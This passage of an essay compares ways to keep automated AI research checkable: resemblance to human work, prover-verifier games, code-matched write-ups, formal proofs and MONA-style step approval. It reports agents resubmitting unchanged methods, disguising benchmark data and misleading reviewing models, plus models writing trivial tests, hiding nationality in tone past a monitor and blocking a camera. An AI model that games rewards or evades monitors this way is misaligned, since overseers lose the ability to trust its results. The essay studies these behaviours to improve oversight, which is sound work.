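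The system found a general program for six families. Physicists already had one for four of them, but not for the other two. In the new solutions, the loop in the code corresponds to a block of the apparatus that repeats as the experiment grows, so the principle is visible in both the program and the diagram. Restricting the form of the answer also made the system more capable, because a general program avoids a separate search for each large layout, which quickly takes too much computation.

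In six more families, the best program gave the right states for the three examples but the wrong ones for larger sizes. One of these programs also added unnecessary crystals. The model failed on the remaining eight families, possibly because no general solution exists with the equipment it could use. The code in the six partly correct cases is as readable as the code that works, so readability does not show that a program is correct. It does make errors easier to find, since a physicist can set N to a larger value and check the prediction. Arlt and colleagues argue that readable code makes the underlying principles easy to uncover, though they did not test this with other physicists.

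### Chips made of tiny squares

Engineers have sometimes accepted designs without explaining them. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published a way to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on wireless chips. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton method divides the area into a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network predicts how any pattern will affect a signal, replacing a slow physical simulation. A search then uses those predictions to choose a pattern in minutes.

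The patterns look random. The group had chips made with some of them, and measurements confirmed that the circuits, including a power amplifier, worked over an unusually wide range of frequencies. Sengupta said of the structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", and added that people still had to correct some of the tool's mistakes.

The lack of an explanation does less harm here than in AI research, because engineers can measure whether a metal structure does its fixed job at every frequency they care about. A training method has to work on future models that nobody can measure yet, so reviewers need some idea of why it works. A metal square is as standard a part as a mirror, but it does nothing recognisable by itself. Physicists who removed the useless components from a detector were left with cavities and filters they could name, whereas removing useless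 squares from a chip leaves another irregular shape.

### Optimisers and learning rules

AI research offers a closer comparison, because two Google teams searched for optimisers in different forms. An optimiser is the rule that sets how a model's weights change at each step of training. Luke Metz and colleagues presented VeLO in 2022, and Xiangning Chen and colleagues presented Lion in 2023.

Chen's team searched over short programs, starting from AdamW, a standard optimiser that people had designed. The winning program contained lines that did little or nothing. The team deleted those and merged others by hand, which left a rule short enough to write out:

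change in weight = −step size × ( sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g) + λ × weight )

Here g is the current gradient (the direction in which the error rises), m is a running average of past gradients, and λ sets how strongly the rule shrinks large weights. Lion uses only the sign of the mixture, so apart from the shrinkage it moves every weight by the same amount. It needs less memory than AdamW, which tracks two running averages, and it improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points.

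Researchers could read the rule without knowing why it worked. Later in 2023, a separate group partly explained it by showing that Lion in effect reduces the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The group could do this analysis because the rule was a formula that mathematicians could work with.

VeLO's rule is itself a neural network, which takes in information about the gradients and outputs the changes to the model's weights. Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). In its creators' tests, it beat carefully tuned standard optimisers on many tasks without any tuning of its own, but it did worse on models much larger, or training runs much longer, than those it was trained on. Researchers can watch how its step sizes change during training, but they cannot simplify the rule by deleting redundant lines, or prove much about how it behaves.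 The two teams used different budgets and tests, so the comparison does not show how much performance, if any, Lion lost by being readable.

A reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 is closer to VeLO. It is a neural network that determines what an agent predicts and how it learns from its experience, and it outperformed the best human-designed rules on a large set of Atari games. The team did not specify what some of the predictions should mean, and later found that these changed sharply before important events, such as a large reward. This gives a rough idea of what information the rule uses, but a reviewer would need much more to predict when the rule will fail.

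A much smaller search produced a readable rule for imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked for a better way to turn a discriminator's output into a reward. A language model combined and altered short pieces of code, starting from four human formulas, and the team tested 200 candidates on one simple video game in three hours. The winner was

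reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × ( tanh(x) + 1 )

where x is the logarithm of how often the expert takes an action in a given situation, divided by how often the learner does. If H and P are those two frequencies, the formula simplifies to

reward = H / (H + P) × H² / (H² + P²)

The first factor is the perfect discriminator's output D, which Damani and colleagues used as a reward. The second also falls as the learner takes an action more often than the expert does, but it falls faster. When the two take an action equally often, the reward is 0.25. If the learner takes it 7.4 times as often, the reward falls by 99%, compared with 82% in Ho and Ermon's method.

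Chirra and colleagues think this explains the rule's success. An untrained learner behaves almost randomly, so it takes many actions far more often than the expert does. The older formula keeps rewarding those actions, while the new one gives them almost no weight. The team tested this idea by trying each factor alone, and both did worse than the product. A second search on the same game found rules with much the same shape. The new rule also beat the human formulas by most measures on games and simulated robots not used in the search. However, it beat Ho and Ermon's formula under only three of five ways of stabilising the discriminator, and it lacks the theoretical guarantees of the human formulas.

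The researchers had a one-line formula and a plausible explanation for it, but they still warn that automated discovery "obscures its properties and behavior" and makes this kind of analysis both difficult and essential. A person who derives a formula from a theory knows from the start what each term is for, whereas here the search supplied the formula and a score, and the team had to work out the reasons from experiments.

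### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In games, people have learned from AI systems' strange moves without a written explanation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol. Players learn as children to place this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some professionals watching thought the operator had made a mistake. David Silver, who helped lead the project, says the move is now part of Go knowledge. Top players also study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

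Go players had plenty of time to absorb these ideas and test them in games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, tried to speed up this kind of learning with the chess program AlphaZero. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the two, treating each direction as a candidate concept. To keep only learnable concepts, the team trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each one and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games accounted for as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

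Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is evidence that people can learn ideas a machine developed without human examples. It also comes close to the second test of legibility, which is predicting what a system will do in a new case.

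This evidence is limited because the study had only four players. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement. The players learned from examples and did not have to state a principle, so they could have improved without being able to explain the concept or notice when AlphaZero misapplied it. The study also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could acquire.

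### Choosing what the search can build

None of these searches rewarded resemblance to human designs, but some limited how strange a design could be by restricting what it could be built from. Urania could arrange mirrors absurdly, but it could not invent a component unknown to physicists. Chen's team and Chirra's team searched through code made of ordinary mathematical operations. Restricting the representation in this way acts as an implicit anchor and avoids some of the problems of a resemblance score. It needs no collection of human examples or trained discriminator, and the system gains nothing by imitating the look of human work.

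In the running example, the laboratory could require every reweighting formula to use at most four terms from a standard list. The search would then exclude the eleven-term method and return the best short formula instead. That formula might score below 78, depending on how much the other seven terms contributed. Lion's redundant lines and Urania's useless components suggest that searches often add unnecessary parts, so a limit might reduce performance only slightly. But simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity, so a laboratory cannot assume the loss will be small.

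Using only familiar parts also rules out some designs. Krenn and colleagues restricted Urania to well-understood optics, and they expect that more exotic quantum technology could bring further, even less intuitive improvements. Even a short formula can be hard to explain. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and colleagues used machine learning to find an equation for the density of dark matter that fits the data better than the human-made one, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it is "lacking the story about how you get there".

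People have been able to explain designs afterwards when they could remove or disable one part at a time, test the result reliably, and connect what remained to a theory they already had. The physicists studying the detectors could do all three, and still needed months of expert work to explain one design. If an automated researcher produced hundreds of methods in a day, people would have time to explain only a few of the most successful. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that new tools for interpretation "will be essential" if physicists are to understand and use such designs.

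In AI research, testing one part of a design usually means training a model again. At half an hour per run, removing the eleven terms in the unexplained formula one at a time takes five and a half hours. But two terms may matter only in combination, and testing every pair would take about another 27 hours. Trying every possible subset would need 2,048 runs, or about 43 days on one machine. The first two sets of tests would be feasible for a laboratory working with a small model. For a method that works only on the largest models, even eleven extra training runs could use more compute than the search that found the method.

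## Would rewarding checkability directly work better?

Explaining a finished method can take more computation than finding it, so it would help if automated researchers produced checkable work from the start. Making their work resemble human work is an indirect way to achieve this. Developers can also reward a system for solutions that a weaker checker judges correctly, require a written account that matches the code or a computer-checkable proof, or reward only steps an overseer endorses in advance. None of these requires a method that a person would have devised.

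### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

A team at OpenAI showed on a small scale that an outcome reward can make work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

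The proposed remedy is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover is a single model with two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. In each training round, a fresh verifier learns from solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against that verifier.

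The game is designed to produce two properties, which real models can only approximate. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

The most successful version of the reward puts convincingness first. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The team subtracts the average, leaving 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the top solution is correct, it earns 1.5, and if the second is wrong, it loses 0.5. Both solutions below the average lose a full point, even if they are correct. A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong one that scores slightly above average. In the sneaky role, wrong solutions above the average gain and correct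 ones lose.

A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The team suspects that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell the roles apart by style without learning to find errors.

This design partly addresses Bowkis and colleagues' objection that training for approval hides errors. The sneaky prover searches for errors that the current verifier misses, and the next verifier learns from them. The verifiers became harder to fool. When the team trained new sneaky provers to attack a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none succeeded after the initial round.

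The improvement carried over to people. In later rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct far more often. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for contractors to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The study also includes a rough comparison with anchoring. The starting model had learned from maths texts that included human-written proofs, and its solutions were easy to check. The team trained every later version with the same small KL penalty towards that model. The penalty didn't keep solutions readable when the team rewarded only correctness, whereas adding the verifier did. A stronger penalty might have worked, but the team didn't try one.

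Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover was weak and its solutions were hard to follow, perhaps because the verifier was too limited to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The method also relies on the verifier missing roughly the same errors that people miss.

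### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model that OpenAI trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the loss at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correctness. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator writes solutions that support wrong answers, as the sneaky prover did. The honest translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer from the solver highly convincing.

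On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the original game was right 22.3% of the time. They note that this model had to write its proof without first working out the answer, which may account for part of the gap. The translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The models were small and old, so the experiment shows only that the tax can be avoided in one simple setting.

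Kim and Lee's translator is a small version of Carter's "translation layer" between AI science and human science. But the translator only has to preserve the final answer, so its argument may differ from the solver's. That is harmless in a maths problem, where any valid argument will do, but in AI research a clear account of the wrong mechanism would mislead a reviewer about what the code does.

Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing collection of school problems. For research, a lab could instead train the verifier to predict whether a method's gain will hold on a larger model. This would bring the game closer to the prediction test of legibility, but every training example would need at least one expensive run.

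### Written accounts tied to code

Chen and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. Before training a model, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" giving the method's motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the score.

Two AI reviewers had to approve the method. One checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model. The other compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. The system scored only the exact code that both reviewers had approved.

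Reviewers therefore get an accurate record, but it can't explain why the method worked, because the agent wrote it before there were any results. A mini-paper on the 78-point method could list all eleven terms correctly and pass the review without helping the reader understand why the method worked. The study did not measure whether people understood the papers or how the papers affected performance. The team tested its system without the shared forum, the literature survey or internet access, but not without the papers.

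Comparing the paper with the code misses some cheating. After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and the team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. The comparison cannot catch this because the paper and the code agree.

Some agents also tried to get banned plans past the reviewers. In ten of the 39 cases, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewing model. Some cases involved both. One agent planned to vary the wording of its data and then defend it as "a generic pressure pattern." None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor could also read the agents' reasoning,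 which is another reason to leave that reasoning out of any anchor.

### Certainty from formal proof

A formal proof breaks a mathematical argument into steps so basic that a computer program can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Writing such proofs used to take experts a very long time. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, they could do it in 30 hours. *Autoformalization is now very easy*, by the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026), describes formalising a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. The result had 270,000 lines, or nearly 1,900 for each page of the original.

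Formalisation also finds errors that human review has missed. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no person had fully understood. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. If an AI had been rewarded for resembling those papers, the errors would have been part of the example it was meant to match.

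Formalisation need not restrict the search, because it can come after the discovery. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the Lean version was ready the next day. Formalisation mainly requires computing time, and developers do not always do it immediately. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third.

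A certificate covers only the formal statement. Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) explains that a proof assistant establishes this statement relative to the axioms and assumptions in use. Someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem. If a formal statement mistakenly concerned numbers that are both even and odd, a computer could verify almost any claim about them, because no such numbers exist. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the October release that nobody had yet compared its formal statements with the original problems. Making that comparison is usually much less work than reading the proofs, since a statement tends to be far shorter than its proof.

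Formal proof has a narrower use in AI research. Researchers could use it to show that the code for the 78-point method computes the stated formula, or that the formula never gives a training example a negative weight. They would still need experiments to find out whether the gain holds on the next model.

### Experts who are certain but do not understand

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but almost no human had understood any of the new proofs at the time, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent many years working towards a proof of the conjecture and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

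Moshkovitz complains that the citations were often irrelevant, that important claims were scattered across the paper, and that it relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Anchoring the paper's form to good human papers might fix some of these writing problems. But the proof also depends on what Moshkovitz calls a "completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike those that researchers in the field normally use. The construction would still be unfamiliar if the paper were better written, though it would be easier to study.

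Experts made faster progress with the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. One day later, Aaronson (2026) outlined both arguments in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Each compresses the problem in a highly nontrivial way and ends with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Aaronson could see how diagonalization should get around one famous obstacle to such proofs, but could not yet explain how the arguments avoid another.

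The Lean versions had already made the theorem more certain than an ordinary journal paper would. Aaronson's partial understanding came from recognising a familiar technique, which modestly supports anchoring concepts. But this is only one expert's early impression, and nobody had rewarded the systems for using familiar techniques.

Aaronson also describes believing a proof before understanding it. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-written proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial takes yes-or-no inputs, stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on its value. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts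 have gone through it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition for people who wanted to learn the argument.

That exposition is a human-made translation of an AI system's work. Three computer scientists did something similar with a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited AI with the main ideas, then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. In both cases, people who knew the field did work that the AI system had not been rewarded for doing.

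OpenAI now treats understanding AI results as a separate stage of research. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its 26 October announcements and organise groups to understand the results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it had already promised clearer exposition in future papers and money for workshops on major AI results.

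Many researchers disliked the arrangement. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a summary of interviews by The Verge, reports that they wanted the whole field to concentrate on the heavy work of checking and questioned why OpenAI should choose the experts in charge. The October release had already left mathematicians struggling to keep up. With a formal proof, people don't need to check every step, but they still have to work to understand it. Aaronson expects that work to be worthwhile, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them on other problems.

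### Approving a step before seeing its result

Approval in advance can be used where no formal proof is possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a Google DeepMind method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make later rewards easy to get. MONA instead gives each step

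reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

and ignores everything that comes later. The overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. A step can be unlike anything a person would have thought of, provided that the overseer can see the point of it.

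Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for writing valid tests and passing them, regardless of how well the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

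In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

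The third task was a grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

The approval could be imperfect, but it had to be independent of results. In the grid world, the team added random errors to it and could still get good behaviour, though with larger errors the agent had to look more than one step ahead. In the loan task, when the team based approval on how well a frozen model completed the task, the system learned to signal nationality to that model through its tone, and the hacking returned.

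MONA systems are designed to ignore later rewards, so they will almost always collect less measured reward than systems that pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the move's value surprised human experts. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

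It also doesn't prevent some hacks. In the programming task, a model could, in one step, write code that recognised the expected tests and printed the right answers. A model can also try to persuade the overseer that a bad step is a good one.

To use MONA in automated research, developers would have to decide what counts as a step. If devising, training and scoring a method were a single step, the benchmark score could be part of the immediate reward, but MONA would not penalize hacks within that step. If each decision were a separate step, someone would have to judge each one before knowing its result. Researchers may not be good at this, as the weak-to-strong agents' success in directions that looked unpromising suggests.

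### A readable version of an alien solution

Approval and anchoring both keep a system away from solutions that people would not understand. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that this may be the wrong aim. He was replying to a proposal to reward an AI model for having internal concepts that people can recognise. Under that proposal, a model with identifiable parts for "diamond" and "robber" would score higher than one whose parts matched nothing familiar. This would anchor the model's internal workings to human concepts.

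Christiano's first objection is that rewarding a model for containing things people find interesting can give it parts that look interesting but have little to do with how it reaches its answers. The reward would have to require a real connection between those parts and the computation, and Christiano knew of no satisfactory way to define one. A research paper could fail in the same way by discussing label noise and learning rates at length when the gain came from something else.

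The deeper objection is that competition gives developers a reason to weaken a penalty on alien solutions. If the most efficient solution to a problem is alien, a developer who penalises it gets a worse result than one who does not. To keep both performance and understanding, the developer needs a readable version that works equally well. Nobody can know in advance which solutions a search will find, so a general method would need every alien solution to have a readable counterpart with the same behaviour and similar complexity.

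The condition about complexity matters because a Lean proof with millions of lines consists entirely of simple steps, yet no one can take in the whole. A readable version has to be short enough to use.

Nobody has shown that such versions always exist, and the examples so far are mixed. Researchers reduced the program that became Lion to a one-line rule, but nobody has found an equally short form of VeLO. Physicists made the neutron-star detector understandable only by giving up half its sensitivity. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has another proof, based on a more natural code, that would be readable where the alien one is not. A different proof of the same theorem is easier to accept than a different training method, though, because the theorem is equally true either way.

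In the running example, an anchor leads the laboratory to choose the human-like method that scores 74. Christiano's argument implies that the laboratory should instead look for a readable version of the method that scores 78, such as a shorter formula that gives the training examples nearly the same weights. The laboratory could then train a model with the shorter formula and check whether it still scores 78. If the score fell to 74, the simplification would have removed whatever made the original better.

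Human examples might still be useful at that stage. Developers could reward the translator for using concepts that researchers know, while leaving the system that searches for methods free to find strange ones. This would avoid much of the loss of capability, but the translator might describe an unfamiliar mechanism in misleadingly familiar terms. Developers would need to check its descriptions with something like Chen and colleagues' comparison of paper and code, and also test them with human readers.

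The table compares the anchor with the four alternatives.

| Method | What it secures | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human work | Output close to human examples in the respects that developers measure | Unknown for automated research; a slight loss from DeepSeek's language reward, a gain from a light penalty in Hanabi | Nobody has tested whether it helps reviewers find errors |
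| Checkability, through a prover-verifier game | Short maths solutions that people can judge in 45 seconds | About 20 percentage points of accuracy; 0.1 points with Kim and Lee's translator, which they did not test on people | Needs known answers, and a verifier that misses roughly what people miss |
| Written account tied to code | An accurate description of the method, fixed before any results | Not measured | An accurate description can still be incomprehensible, and repeated submissions pass |
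| Formal proof | Certainty that the formal statement follows from its axioms | No known loss of capability; one to two days of computing for several recent research results | Does not explain why a result is true or cover experimental claims |
| Approval of steps in advance | No reward for multi-step hacks that depend on later results | Lower measured reward in Farquhar and colleagues' programming and loan tasks, but better programs | Hacks within one step, and good ideas that the overseer does not recognise |
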